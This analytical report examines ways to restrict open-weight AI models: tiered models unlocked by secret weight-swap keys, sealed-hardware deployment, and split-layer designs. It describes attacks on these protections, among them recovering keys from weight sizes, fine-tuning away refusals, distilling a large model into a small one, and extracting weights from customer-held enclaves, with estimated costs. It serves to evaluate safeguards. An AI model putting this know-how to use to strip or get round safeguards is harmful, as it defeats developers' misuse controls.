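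In private fine-tuning, the developer freezes R and trains only S, running the keyed configuration on the restricted data. S is still part of the public model, so changing it could damage the public configuration's ordinary abilities. The team therefore adds a penalty:

loss = ℓ_private(K(θ)) + β · KL(p_before ‖ p_now)

The first term is the keyed configuration's error on the private data. In the second, p_before is the public configuration's next-token probabilities at the end of pretraining, and p_now is its current next-token probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_before · log(p_before / p_now), summed over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The team set β to 0.1.

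| Stage | Text | Weights the key moves (S) | All other weights (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pretraining | Public | Learn from the keyed configuration only | Learn from both configurations equally |
| Private fine-tuning | Private, plus public text for the penalty | Learn from the keyed configuration, held back by the penalty | Frozen |

The penalty uses only public text. It keeps the public configuration's English performance steady, but the loss does not penalize that configuration for improving on the private subject. Training therefore doesn't guarantee that the public configuration will remain weak on that subject, and only experiments can show whether it does.

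The public configuration can also learn a restricted subject during pretraining. If the public text includes virology papers, both configurations learn virology, and the key does not protect that knowledge. A tiered model replaces the withheld module, but a developer would still have to filter the pretraining data and deal with unlabeled documents, a problem that Roland and colleagues' modules partly solved.

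### What the keyed configuration learned

The team trained one model with 180 million weights on 18 billion tokens of English web text and another with 650 million weights on 65 billion. Because models this small can't do anything dangerous, the team used three harmless substitutes for a restricted capability.

To test a broad skill, the researchers fine-tuned the larger model on 4 billion tokens of Spanish. The keyed configuration's error on Spanish fell steadily and its English didn't get worse, while the public configuration got no better at Spanish. Given the start of a sentence about the capital of Spain, the keyed configuration continued in good Spanish that it was one of the cities in the province of Madrid, but didn't name the city. The public configuration repeated fragments such as "español". An experiment with Portuguese gave similar results.

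They also taught the larger model to follow instructions. Gpt-oss-120b judged the answers on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares pairs of answers to the same instruction. Within 500 training steps, the keyed configuration's win rate rose from about 50% to above 85%, and the public configuration's fell to about 15%. The two rates start level and add up to about 100%, so the judge was probably comparing the two configurations with each other. In that case, the keyed configuration's improvement alone would lower the public configuration's win rate, so the fall to 15% isn't evidence that the public configuration got worse. The public configuration's prediction error stayed flat, which fits this reading.

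To test recall of precise facts, the team invented 400 people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. They wrote each person's four facts in all 24 possible orders, making 9,600 short biographies, and trained the smaller model on them about 27 times. At test time the model saw three facts about a person and had to complete the fourth exactly. The keyed configuration got all 400 people right, and the public configuration got none right.

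The separation is clean in all three cases. The keyed configuration also learned Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained from the same weights, so the swaps themselves don't seem to limit what a customer gets.

### The cost of training

Running both configurations at every step roughly doubles the compute needed for pretraining, and the team trained its main models this way. In a separate set of runs with the smaller model, the team trained the keyed configuration only once every f steps, which adds about 100/f percent more compute. With f = 20, or about 5% more compute, the keyed configuration performed nearly as well as when it was trained at every step. The remaining difference almost disappeared after fine-tuning on Spanish.

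The 5% does not include the extra training the public configuration needed, which was about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same error on English. Together, the two increases mean about 11% more computing for a public model of equal quality, if both figures hold in larger models. That is a lot of money for a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, but GRAM also made the public core somewhat weaker, and training a separate model for each tier costs far more.

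### Three attacks without the key

The team tested the lock against people who have all the weights, using the model that had memorized the 400 biographies.

In the first attack, the attacker has half of the biographies, fine-tunes the public configuration on them, and can change any weight. This did not bring back the other half, as it should have if the lock worked like a password. The model memorized the 200 biographies in the training half within a few epochs (passes through the data) but scored zero on the other 200 even after 100 epochs. Two models that had never seen any biographies, one tiered and one ordinary, behaved the same way. So the attacked model got no measurable advantage from having the missing facts stored somewhere in its weights.

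This is an improvement on password-locked models, where training on one area unlocked others. It shows that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't accidentally trigger a general unlocking of the tiered model. But unrelated facts are easy to protect. Alice's salary gives no clue to Bob's, so an attacker can't work out the second half of the facts from the first and needs the model to reproduce it word for word. Skills are different because knowing part of one helps with learning the rest. A fairer test would give the attacker a small amount of Spanish text and compare how quickly two public configurations learn the language, one from a model whose keyed configuration can use Spanish and one from a model never trained on Spanish. If the first learned faster, the skill would be leaking. The team had already trained suitable models but reports neither this test nor fine-tuning on unrelated text, which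 was enough to undo circuit breaking in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments.

Another attacker might have only part of the key, perhaps from a damaged file or a careless customer. To test this case, the team applied random portions of the key, from 5% upwards, with 100 random draws at each size. Recall of the biographies stayed near zero until more than 90% of the swaps were in place, then rose steeply, so having 85% of the key was hardly better than having 5%. The team compares the key to a cryptographic secret, which is also useless until it is almost complete.

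The comparison is generous because an attacker doesn't have to judge a guess by whether it produces secret biographies. The developer also trained the keyed configuration to predict ordinary English, so the attacker could try some swaps and check how well the rearranged model predicts English. If each correct swap slightly improves the score, the attacker might find the key piece by piece without any private data. The partial-key test can't rule this out, because it measured only recall of the biographies. The Qwen experiment gives some grounds for concern, since the damage grew gradually with the number of swaps. But Qwen had no second configuration to find, so it may be a poor guide. The paper lists structured searches for the key among the untested attacks.

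The third attack uses the sizes of the weights, because the neurons that the key moves tend to have smaller weights than the others after private fine-tuning. The team simulated an attacker who knows how many units the key involves and how they are grouped, and who picks the smallest ones in each layer. This attacker correctly identified about 54% of the units in the biography model and 52% in the Spanish one, compared with roughly 5% for random picking. The trace is therefore strong, although a real attacker might not know the numbers and groupings.

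Knowing which neurons the key moves doesn't reveal where each one goes. The 1,756 neurons in the smaller model's key could form pairs in so many ways that the number has almost 2,500 digits. That is too many to try, but a large number of possible keys isn't enough to make a lock secure. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10^26 keys, and people solve such ciphers with pencil and paper because some letters are more common than others. An attacker may be able to use the sizes of the weights in a similar way, especially combined with other clues. The team suggests adding a term to the loss that keeps the sizes alike, which would remove this particular trace.

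The paper neither offers nor claims a proof of security. Goldwasser and colleagues based their undetectable backdoors on a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard, but nothing connects finding this key to such a problem. The team mentions that an attacker could try structured searches, study the model's activations, or combine an analysis of the weights with knowledge of the task. A method found in 2030 would unlock every copy downloaded in 2026, whereas no analysis of a published core can recover a module that the developer withheld from it.

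### Routes that leave the lock alone

Someone who has the public configuration can still teach it a restricted skill from other data. In the half-biographies test, the locked model learned the 200 biographies it was given about as fast as the ordinary model. The team taught the keyed configuration Spanish in about 10 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, and anyone with a similar collection of Spanish text could presumably teach the public configuration the same skill with similar computing power and time. The key adds the most protection when the restricted data is itself secret, such as a company's internal records or unpublished research. For material in the open literature, the public configuration is at best as hard to retrain as a model with filtered training data.

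A customer who has applied the key can save the rearranged weights as an ordinary model file, and anyone who receives that file can run it without the key. The recipient can also work out the key by comparing the file with the published one, because the swapped blocks contain the same numbers in different places. The key itself is easy to share, since it is a few kilobytes for the models tested. Every customer of a tier has the same key, so the key alone doesn't show who leaked it.

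### Testing by outsiders

There doesn't seem to be an independent replication of tiered models or a published attack on them yet. Four days after *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* was published in June 2026, its Hugging Face discussion page had only a comment from one of the paper's authors, but four days is too soon for that to mean much.

The team has since released a series of tiered models with 20 million to 650 million weights, which makes outside testing fairly easy. The page for one of them, McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, provides the secret key alongside the weights, so researchers can attack the model and check their answer. Because the page lists only general English web text as training data, this model probably has no private skill to extract. Researchers can still use it to test whether they can recover the key from the weights, and repeating the test across the series would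 show whether this gets easier or harder as models grow.

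## How the answer changes with more tiers and larger models

In a tiered language model, a secret key rearranges some of the published weights. Such models have so far had at most 650 million weights and usually a single key. The largest published models have thousands of times as many weights, and a developer like Anthropic already sorts its customers into several tiers. More tiers mean more secret keys, and usually more people who hold them. A larger model costs an attacker more to run, but in 2026 the extra cost is lower than the model's size suggests.

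### The size of a key and of an adapter

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* gives the small size of keys as one reason to use them. It compares a key that moves 5% of the weights with a LoRA adapter that adds weights equal to 1% of the model. The model with 180 million weights learned Spanish about equally well with either one.

| Weights in the model | 1% adapter | 5% key | Adapter size divided by key size |
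|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 3 MiB | 5.85 KiB | 560 |
| 650 million | 11 MiB | 12.71 KiB | 859 |
| 1 billion | 16 MiB | 16.70 KiB | 995 |
| 100 billion | 1.9 GiB | 265.58 KiB | 7,378 |
| 200 billion | 3.7 GiB | 539.06 KiB | 7,140 |

The team trained tiered models only at the first two sizes and calculated the other rows. It's unclear whether a 200-billion-weight model would need an adapter as large as 1%. *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*, a page from Fireworks AI, which sells model training, claims that even an adapter with an inner dimension of 1 can meaningfully steer a model's behavior. An adapter that must store a lot of new knowledge probably needs to be much bigger.

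From the first row to the last, the adapter grows by a factor of about 1,100, in step with the model, while the key grows by a factor of only 92. The key grows more slowly because it only lists which parts of the model swap places, whereas the adapter stores new values. Recording a swap of two neurons takes a few dozen bits however many weights each neuron has, and neurons in larger models usually have more weights.

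The smallest possible key file depends on how many keys there are to choose from. Suppose the model has N positions and the key makes k swaps. There are C(N, 2k) ways to choose the 2k positions that take part. Any one of them then has 2k − 1 possible partners, the next unpaired position has 2k − 3, and so on down to 1. The number of keys is therefore

M(N, k) = C(N, 2k) × (2k − 1) × (2k − 3) × … × 1 = N! / [(N − 2k)! × 2^k × k!]

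and it takes log₂ M bits to specify one of them. With 5 swaps among 100 positions, there are about 1.73 × 10^13 ways to choose the ten positions and 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 945 ways to pair them. This gives about 1.6 × 10^16 keys, so a key fits in 54 bits, or seven bytes.

The team applies the formula to attention heads and neurons separately and adds the results. This slightly overstates the size, because the formula counts swaps within a layer, which the method doesn't use. The table's 5.85 KiB for the smallest model's key also doesn't quite fit the 880 swaps listed elsewhere in the paper. By the formula, 880 swaps would take at most about 3.3 KiB even if the model had a million neurons, so the table presumably assumes a key with more swaps. Either way, the key would be tiny compared with the adapter.

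### Whether adapters become impractical

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* claims that securely distributing learned parameters becomes impractical as models grow or tiers multiply, but file size doesn't support this. At two bytes per weight, a model with 200 billion weights takes 400 gigabytes and its adapter takes 4 gigabytes, 1% as much. At 100 megabits per second, the model takes about nine hours to download and the adapter about five minutes, so anyone who can download the model can also download the adapter. Twenty adapters would take up a fifth as much space as the model, and most customers would need only one or two.

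A 539 KiB key is easier to store safely, because it could fit inside a small tamper-resistant device that would have no room for 4 gigabytes. But it is also easier to leak, because an employee could email it, and a security team watching for large transfers out of the network would probably miss it. The difference in leak risk is modest, since 4 gigabytes fits on any memory stick.

The paper has a better argument about servers that handle several tiers at once. Processors work most efficiently when they handle many requests together, and adapters of different sizes complicate this, though companies have built software to deal with it. Fireworks AI says of its own product that one copy of the base weights can serve many adapters, and that each additional adapter costs close to nothing to run. Keys also slow serving, because the team's software rewrites the affected weights whenever someone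 applies one. The rewrite takes under 4 milliseconds for models of up to 1 billion weights and about 41 milliseconds for one with 30 billion. The team suggests leaving the weights in place and looking up their new positions through an index, which would let one server mix public and keyed requests, but it hasn't built this.

### Three tiers in one model

The team also trained a model of 180 million weights with three keys, each moving a different 5% of the weights. A tier-1 customer applies the first key, a tier-2 customer the first two, and a tier-3 customer all three, so every tier includes the abilities of the tiers below it.

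At each step of pretraining, the team ran the public configuration and one keyed configuration, rotating through the three keyed configurations. It then trained the tier-1 configuration on German, the tier-2 configuration on Turkish and the tier-3 configuration on Spanish, using 2 billion tokens of each. As with a single key, each stage changed only the weights that the new key moves. A penalty again protected ordinary English, but now in every configuration, and a second penalty kept the lower tiers from losing the languages they had already learned.

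Each configuration learned its language, and the lower tiers kept theirs. Loss on English varied by less than 0.005 nats, whereas the team's models with 180 million and 650 million weights differ by about 0.34 nats. The keyed weights were also somewhat harder to spot by their size. The attack that looks for unusually small or large weights identified at most 41% of the units overall, compared with 54% in the single-key model that memorized biographies.

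Three different languages are a fairly easy test, because knowing German doesn't help much with Turkish. Real tiers might instead be stages of one subject, with textbook virology in tier 1 and advanced laboratory methods in tier 2. A tier-1 customer's model would already cover much of what tier 2 builds on, so the customer might need only a little extra data to add the rest by fine-tuning.

Adding tiers also lengthens training. Fine-tuning the three-tier model took about 27.5 hours on eight processors, compared with 2.5 hours for one language in a model of the same size. That is 11 times as long for three times as much text. A likely reason is that the penalties require running the model in many configurations at each step. With N tiers, the stage for tier i compares N + 1 configurations on English and i − 1 on private text. The total over all stages is 15 comparisons for three tiers and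 610 for twenty. To train each new tier, the developer also needs the private data of every tier below it, which could be awkward if the data belongs to different organizations.

### Hierarchies and compartments

If each tier had its own separate block of 5% of the weights, 20 tiers would use up the whole model, and private fine-tuning would eventually change every weight the public configuration runs on. The public model would probably get worse well before that, since ten tiers would already cover half the weights. A developer could use smaller blocks, but in the team's tests on Spanish, smaller keys left the keyed configuration with a higher error on the private text.

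A hierarchy also doesn't suit every set of customers. A vaccine laboratory needs virology but not exploit code, and a security firm needs the reverse. In the three-tier model, a customer can't have Spanish alone, because applying only the third key would put the weights in an arrangement that the model never used in training. The team's experiment on Qwen-3-8B suggests that untrained arrangements work badly. A developer could try to make each capability separately unlockable by applying random combinations of keys during pretraining, but the team tested only the hierarchy.

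Optional modules make compartments easy to create, because a developer who trains n modules that can each be turned on or off, as in Roland and colleagues' modular pretraining, can assemble 2^n different profiles from one training run.

| Restricted subjects | Access levels in a hierarchy, including public | Weights left outside 5% key blocks | Profiles from optional modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 85% | 8 |
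| 10 | 11 | 50% | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 0% | 1,048,576 |

The last column counts combinations, and some of them may not work well. Roland and colleagues had good results with four modules together, but the refusal adapters in Locket began to block neighboring subjects once six or more were attached. Twenty modules give about a million profiles, which is too many to test before release, so a developer would have to check the ones that customers ask for.

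### The risk of a leak grows with the number of holders

If each organization that holds a key has a probability p of leaking it in a given year, and leaks are independent, the probability that at least one of n organizations leaks it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each holder has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 10 holders and 99% with 500. It is 87% with 200 holders, about the number of organizations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing in June 2026. To keep the annual risk at 10% with 500 holders, each holder's risk would have to be about 0.02%, or one leak per holder in roughly 4,700 years.

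The 1% figure is only an illustration, and treating leaks as independent is a simplification. A single flaw in widely used software could expose many holders in the same week. Leaks would then cluster, and the chance of at least one in a given year would be lower than the formula gives. On the other hand, thieves have many more places to try when 500 organizations hold a secret, and a few careless holders can account for most of the risk.

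A hierarchy has an advantage here because the most dangerous key can have the fewest holders. If 500 organizations hold the first key, 50 of them also hold the second, and 10 of those hold the third, the annual risks are about 99%, 40% and 10%. With optional modules, each subject's risk depends only on how many customers receive its module.

A company can cancel a leaked password to a hosted service because its server checks every login, but a developer can't cancel a leaked key to published weights. The key is the correct list of swaps for a file that people already have, and no server checks it. Because the developer has to choose the key before pretraining, changing it would mean training a new model, and the old key would still unlock every copy of the old one.

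Giving each customer a separate key would help trace a leak, but the model would have to learn to work in a different arrangement for each key, and 500 separate blocks of 5% wouldn't fit. Leaked adapters can't be cancelled either, but a developer could put tiny differences into each customer's copy to identify the source of a leak, without retraining the base model.

### How much memory Kimi K3 needs

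Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on July 27, 2026, is the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Like FlexOlmo, it is a mixture of experts. AMD (2026), which makes processors for running such models, lists the dimensions. Of the 93 layers, 92 contain 896 experts each, and every expert has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 weights. The experts therefore hold

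92 × 896 × 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 ≈ 2.72 trillion weights.

Moonshot stores each of these weights in four bits, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a profile of the model. Each group of 32 weights also shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight, so the experts take up 1,446 gigabytes. The rest of the model, stored mostly at two bytes per weight, adds about 114 gigabytes. The total of about 1.56 terabytes matches AMD's measurement of the published file. K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes if every weight were stored in two bytes.

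K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for any one token, but this doesn't let a much smaller machine run it at normal speed. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in the processors' memory.

A single machine with eight of the newest processors is enough to run K3. AMD ran it on eight of its MI355X processors, each with 288 GiB of memory. The weights take up 191 GiB on each processor, and AMD estimates that a conversation of a million tokens would add about 14 GiB, leaving 83 GiB free. *Kimi K3*, an installation guide for vLLM, a widely used program for running models, gives the same minimum of eight for AMD's processors and for Nvidia's GB300. On the older Nvidia H200, vLLM spreads the model over two machines. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要?*, estimates that running K3 at a practical speed takes 12 to 16 H200 processors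 and a setup costing 100 to 200 million yen, or very roughly $1 million. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors, presumably for companies serving many customers at once.

K3 has seven times as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B but needs just under four times as much memory as Llama's eight-bit version, because Moonshot trained K3 to work with four-bit weights.

These dimensions also show that a key doesn't always stay small. K3's experts are fairly narrow, but there are so many that they contain about 253 million neurons in total. Swapping 5% of those neurons would take about 6.3 million swaps, and the key would take up about 27 megabytes by the counting formula. That is 50 times the size calculated for the 200-billion-weight model, although K3 has only 14 times as many weights. A 1% adapter for K3 would still be far larger, at about 56 gigabytes. The team that invented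 tiered models hasn't tried them on a mixture of experts.

### Size as a barrier to misuse

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that the largest open-weight models are harder to misuse because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* similarly predicts that K3's size will limit who can run it, and that cloud providers and larger companies will be the first to offer it at scale. Size does limit casual users, but a million-dollar purchase price for the machines overstates the barrier, because nobody has to buy them.

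SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts a large cloud company's own cost at $1.22 an hour for an H200 and $2.31 for a GB300, based on surveys from July 2026. Sixteen H200s cost their owner about $20 an hour, and eight GB300s about $18. Renters pay more, but even at triple these costs, a week of continuous private use would cost just under $10,000.

People who use K3 through a hosting company don't need their own machine. In November, Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) listed K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and a newer version, K3.1 Pro, at a third less. But a hosting company can refuse requests and keep records, so someone with harmful plans has a reason to pay for a private copy, which may cost only a little more. A Hugging Face user describes tests in which K3 produced 370 tokens per second for a single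 user on GB300 processors. If eight processors can sustain that speed, they would produce about 32 million tokens a day and cost their owner about $14 per million.

Fine-tuning every weight would be a much bigger job, requiring more than 22 terabytes of memory, or about 160 H200s, if Solaiman and colleagues' figure for Llama 3.1 405B is scaled up to K3's size. Adapters avoid most of this memory requirement. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running models, trained a LoRA adapter directly on K3's published four-bit weights, using the same processors for training and for generating answers. Over 12 hours, K3's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. LMSYS didn't test refusals, but its run shows that outsiders can substantially change K3's behavior in half a day.

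O'Brien and colleagues' attack on a model trained on filtered data allows a rough estimate of what a similar attack on K3 would cost. Their attack took about 34 processor-hours on a model with 6.9 billion weights. K3 uses about 15 times as many weights for each token, so training on the same amount of text would take about 510 H200-hours, which would cost the processors' owner about $620. Splitting a model across 16 processors wastes some of their capacity, and renters pay a markup, so the real bill could easily be ten times higher. That is still far below the millions of dollars that Wallace and colleagues assumed their attacker could spend.

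Skill may be a bigger obstacle than money. Fireworks AI calls fine-tuning a frontier model "genuinely hard" and sells a service that trains adapters for K3, charging by the token. Such a service removes most of the difficulty, but it also lets the provider inspect the training data. Fine-tuning a small model takes little money or skill. Beam, which rents out processors, estimates in *tinker model pricing* that fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 50 million tokens costs about $5 in rented processor time, or $20 through Tinker, a hosted training service.

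Compression lowers K3's hardware requirements, but less than it does for most models. The usual method is to cut each weight from 16 bits to four, and as a Hugging Face user pointed out, K3's weights already have four. Going lower reduces accuracy. Clore.ai's *kimi k2*, a guide from a marketplace for rented processors, describes a copy of K3's predecessor, which has 1 trillion weights, compressed to about 375 gigabytes. The guide gives a speed of 5 to 10 tokens per second on a single gaming processor with 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory. That speed looks optimistic, because the file is bigger than the machine's entire memory and part of it would have to stay on disk. At the same rate of compression, K3 would take up about 1.05 terabytes, still far too much for a home computer. Volunteers did post compressed copies of K3 soon after its release, as Raymond notes.

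Distilling K3 into a small model is a better way around the size barrier. At K3's list price, 50 million tokens of answers cost $750, and training an 8-billion-weight model on them costs another $5 to $20. The resulting model can run on a personal computer. It would probably learn a narrow skill, such as writing a certain kind of phishing message, much better than it would learn K3's ability to work through a long and unfamiliar problem. Size therefore gives the most protection for the hardest tasks, and that protection shrinks as smaller published models improve.

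Size also limits who can use a tampered copy. Someone who trains an adapter that removes K3's refusals can share it as freely as a modified small model, but anyone who downloads it still needs eight to sixteen expensive processors, or a company willing to run the modified model for them.

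## Weights delivered in sealed hardware or split with a server

A developer can also put a model in a customer's building without giving the customer a readable copy. It can send encrypted weights that can be read only inside a sealed area of the processor. Or it can hand over most of the model openly and keep a small part sealed or on its own server. The usual customers are organizations such as hospitals and banks that don't want to send sensitive data to another company. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to its design for such deployments, a hosted service protects the developer's model and open weights protect the customer's data, while sealed hardware protects both.

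### From an encrypted file to a running model

A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that encrypts code and data to hide them from the machine's operator. Early versions had little memory and needed specially written software, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Newer processors can seal off a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so ordinary software for running models works inside it. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* notes that prompts, weights and activations also pass through the memory of the graphics processors, so those processors need the same protection.

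Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* describes roughly this sequence:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them with an image of the virtual machine that will run them. The customer can copy these files but can't use the weights without a decryption key.
2. The customer's operator starts the virtual machine on approved hardware, which records a fingerprint of the software as it loads.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprint, and the virtual machine sends it to a key-release service. This proof of which code is running, and on what kind of machine, is called attestation.
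4. The service compares the proof with a list of approved versions. If they match, it sends the decryption key into the virtual machine.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and answers requests. The operator can switch the machine off or disconnect it, but can't read the weights.

Anyone who holds published weights can run them without the software safeguards. Attestation prevents this for sealed models. If a customer removes a filter or adds code that saves the weights to disk, the software's fingerprint changes and the service won't release the key.

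Irregular, a security company that wrote a white paper on the method with Anthropic, explains that the processor still has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. The weights are therefore only as secure as the hardware.

These five steps don't include an expiry date. A virtual machine that has the key can keep using it until the machine shuts down, so a developer that wants to end access sooner has to make the software renew its permission at regular intervals.

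### Gemini on a customer's machine

Google sells this arrangement for its closed Gemini models through Google Distributed Cloud (GDC), a line of products for running Google's services on other people's premises. The customer buys and maintains the hardware, and Google installs and manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*.

According to Google Cloud's *how it works* page, the model runs on one specific Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 processors, which a Google technician must set up on site. Prompts stay on the customer's network, but the machine needs a constant internet connection so that Google can keep checking the attestation. If this regular signal, or heartbeat, stops for more than 30 continuous minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. In mid-2026 the page listed only one supported model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast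 and fairly cheap model from 2025. Customers who wanted Google's strongest model still had to use it on Google's servers.

Some customers can't allow any outside connection. Cirrascale, which sells Gemini on Google's platform, advertises a "fully air-gapped" version, which has no link to other networks and so can't send a heartbeat to Google. To make such a machine expire, a developer would need to build in a clock that the customer can't set back, or periodically send someone with a new key.

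Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* page lists SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, which works with Dell to protect its weights on customers' premises. It also lists Deepgram, which does the same for voice models.

### Which hosted controls return

Sealed hardware can restore most of the controls that publication removes, but several of them depend on contact with the developer.

| Control | How it can work in a sealed machine | Contact with the developer |
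|---|---|---|
| Access tiers | The key service unlocks the model only inside the software approved for that customer | When the machine starts |
| Input and output filters | They run inside the sealed area, where the customer can't remove them | None while running |
| Rate limits | The sealed software counts requests | None, if a restart can't reset the count |
| Revocation | The key service refuses the next start or renewal | Regular, for a quick cutoff |
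| Patches | The key service stops approving the old version | At the next start or renewal |
| Logging | The sealed software records requests | Needed before the developer can see the records |

A developer can offer different tiers of access even when two customers receive identical weights. For example, Anthropic could send everyone the same encrypted file for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and set the key service to approve the version without cyber safeguards only for vetted customers.

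Revocation depends on who runs the key service. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* describes a setup that uses products from Fortanix, which offers its tools both online and on-premises. If the service runs on the developer's side, the developer can end access by refusing a request for the key. If it runs in the customer's building, the machine can work without an outside connection, but the developer has to trust whoever administers the service.

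Logging is the hardest control to restore, because it conflicts with the reason customers buy these machines. In Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, the customer decides what the system records and how long to keep it, and the developer has no access to the operational logs. The developer therefore can't spot an attack that is visible only across many requests or many customers. It could program the sealed software to report the number of blocked requests without their text, or to stop answering after too many blocked requests. These measures would catch clumsy misuse, but the developer's staff would have no text to review. Anthropic's strategy of catching jailbreaks before they spread would work much less well on these machines than on its own servers.

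### The cost in speed

Confidential mode slows recent processors only a little. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% loss in throughput on Nvidia H100s, and the loss shrank as the system handled more requests at once or longer inputs.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the newer B200 with and without protection on the same physical machine. The performance loss was 1% to 3% with a careful setup, but 30% to 40% with standard software. They attribute most of the loss to bad settings. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company that sells this technology, so an independent repeat would be useful.

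The delay comes mainly from moving data, because the processor's arithmetic runs at full speed. In the setup described in *EnclaveX* (2026), everything that enters or leaves the sealed area needs an extra copy between trusted and untrusted memory. Asad and Grunseid divide the delay into a fixed delay for each operation that the main processor hands over, which matters less when many requests share it, and a delay from encrypting traffic between graphics processors. A model spread over eight processors may therefore slow down more than one that fits on a single chip. Switching models is also slower in confidential mode, according to earlier work cited in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), which could inconvenience a site that keeps a separate model for each tier.

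### The customer has the machine

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken some trusted execution environments. Nvidia's design is not meant to protect against physical attacks or side channels, which leak information through things like timing or power use. It is also not meant to protect against flaws in the software that runs the model, or against a dishonest or hacked administrator of the key service.

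Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a machine in a cloud company's guarded data center, but it leaves a much bigger gap when the machine is in the customer's building, because the customer is the party that isn't supposed to see the weights. A bank with a signed contract and a reputation to protect probably won't take its server to a laboratory, but a foreign intelligence service that bought one through a front company might. One success would be enough, because the extracted weights would run anywhere and the key service couldn't stop them. The risk also grows with the number of machines delivered, as it does with the number of organizations that hold a key.

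### Sealing two layers out of 80

*A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing only a small part of the model. Its design, SOLID, puts the bottom layers, which process the text first, in a secure environment on the customer's premises. The customer gets the remaining layers in readable form and can fine-tune them on its own data. The whole model stops working without its bottom layers, whereas withholding a module removes only one subject.

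The obvious attack is to rebuild the missing layers. Huang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows how the sealed layers are built, can send the model any input, and sees both the final answer and the activations that leave the sealed part. The attacker fills the gap with new layers that have random weights, then trains in one of three ways:

- Train the whole model, including the open layers, to reproduce the original's answers.
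- Train only the new layers to reproduce those answers.
- Train the new layers to reproduce the activations that came out of the sealed ones.

The team used 51,000 examples and compared the rebuilt model with the original on 16 benchmarks. The results below are for an attacker who retrained all of Llama2-70B, which has 80 layers.

| Sealed part | Rebuilt model's average score, as a share of the original's | Rebuilt model's MMLU score | Coding score after customer fine-tuning | Finance score after customer fine-tuning |
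|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 layers | 22.6% | 23.0% | 24.9 | 37.5 |
| Bottom two | 21.7% | 23.2% | 44.0 | 87.5 |
| Top two | 74.9% | 63.6% | 42.4 | 87.9 |

Sealing the top two layers hardly protected the model, but sealing the bottom two left the attacker with nothing useful. In that case the rebuilt model scored at about chance on MMLU and the other multiple-choice tests, and zero on mathematics and coding, so a score of 22% doesn't mean that the attacker recovered a fifth of the model's ability. The other two ways of training did no better.

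Huang and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem about an idealized, infinitely deep model with attention layers but no feed-forward blocks. If the rebuilt layer comes early enough, the later layers magnify its errors until the output is the same for every token. Real models behave somewhat like this, but the depth at which protection weakens varies a lot. Sealing any one layer before the fourteenth worked well in Llama2-7B, but in the smaller Phi-2, only sealing the first pair of layers gave good protection.

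The attack was fairly weak, however. In the largest test, on Llama2-7B, raising the number of examples to 500,000 increased the rebuilt model's relative score only from 25.3% to 25.8%. At 512 tokens each, those examples contain at most 256 million tokens, less text than O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. A customer can query its own machine far more often than that unless the sealed part limits requests. Copying two layers from their exact inputs and outputs also looks like a much smaller task than training a 70-billion-weight model from scratch. Both attacks failed completely in these tests, so equal scores don't show that sealing two layers is as safe as sealing all 80, because a better attack might succeed against only one of them.

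Speed was one reason for splitting the model. Huang and colleagues consider the overhead of sealing a whole large model prohibitive, which is true of older enclaves that rely on the main processor. *SecureInfer* (2025) describes a similar design that keeps sensitive parts of Llama 2 in an Intel enclave and sends the heavy arithmetic to an unprotected graphics processor. The split model ran up to 4.7 times as fast as the same model entirely inside the enclave. On recent graphics processors, sealing the whole model slows it by 1% to 8%, so speed is no longer a strong reason to seal only a part. The better reason now is that customers can adapt the open layers freely.

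The customer's freedom to fine-tune the open layers makes the split a poor safeguard against misuse. Fine-tuning those layers worked nearly as well as fine-tuning the full model, so a customer could presumably train away refusals just as easily. The split does protect the developer's property, and it lets the developer cut a customer off by disabling the sealed layers. Those layers could also contain an input filter, because they process the text first. An output filter would have to come after the open layers, where the customer could remove it.

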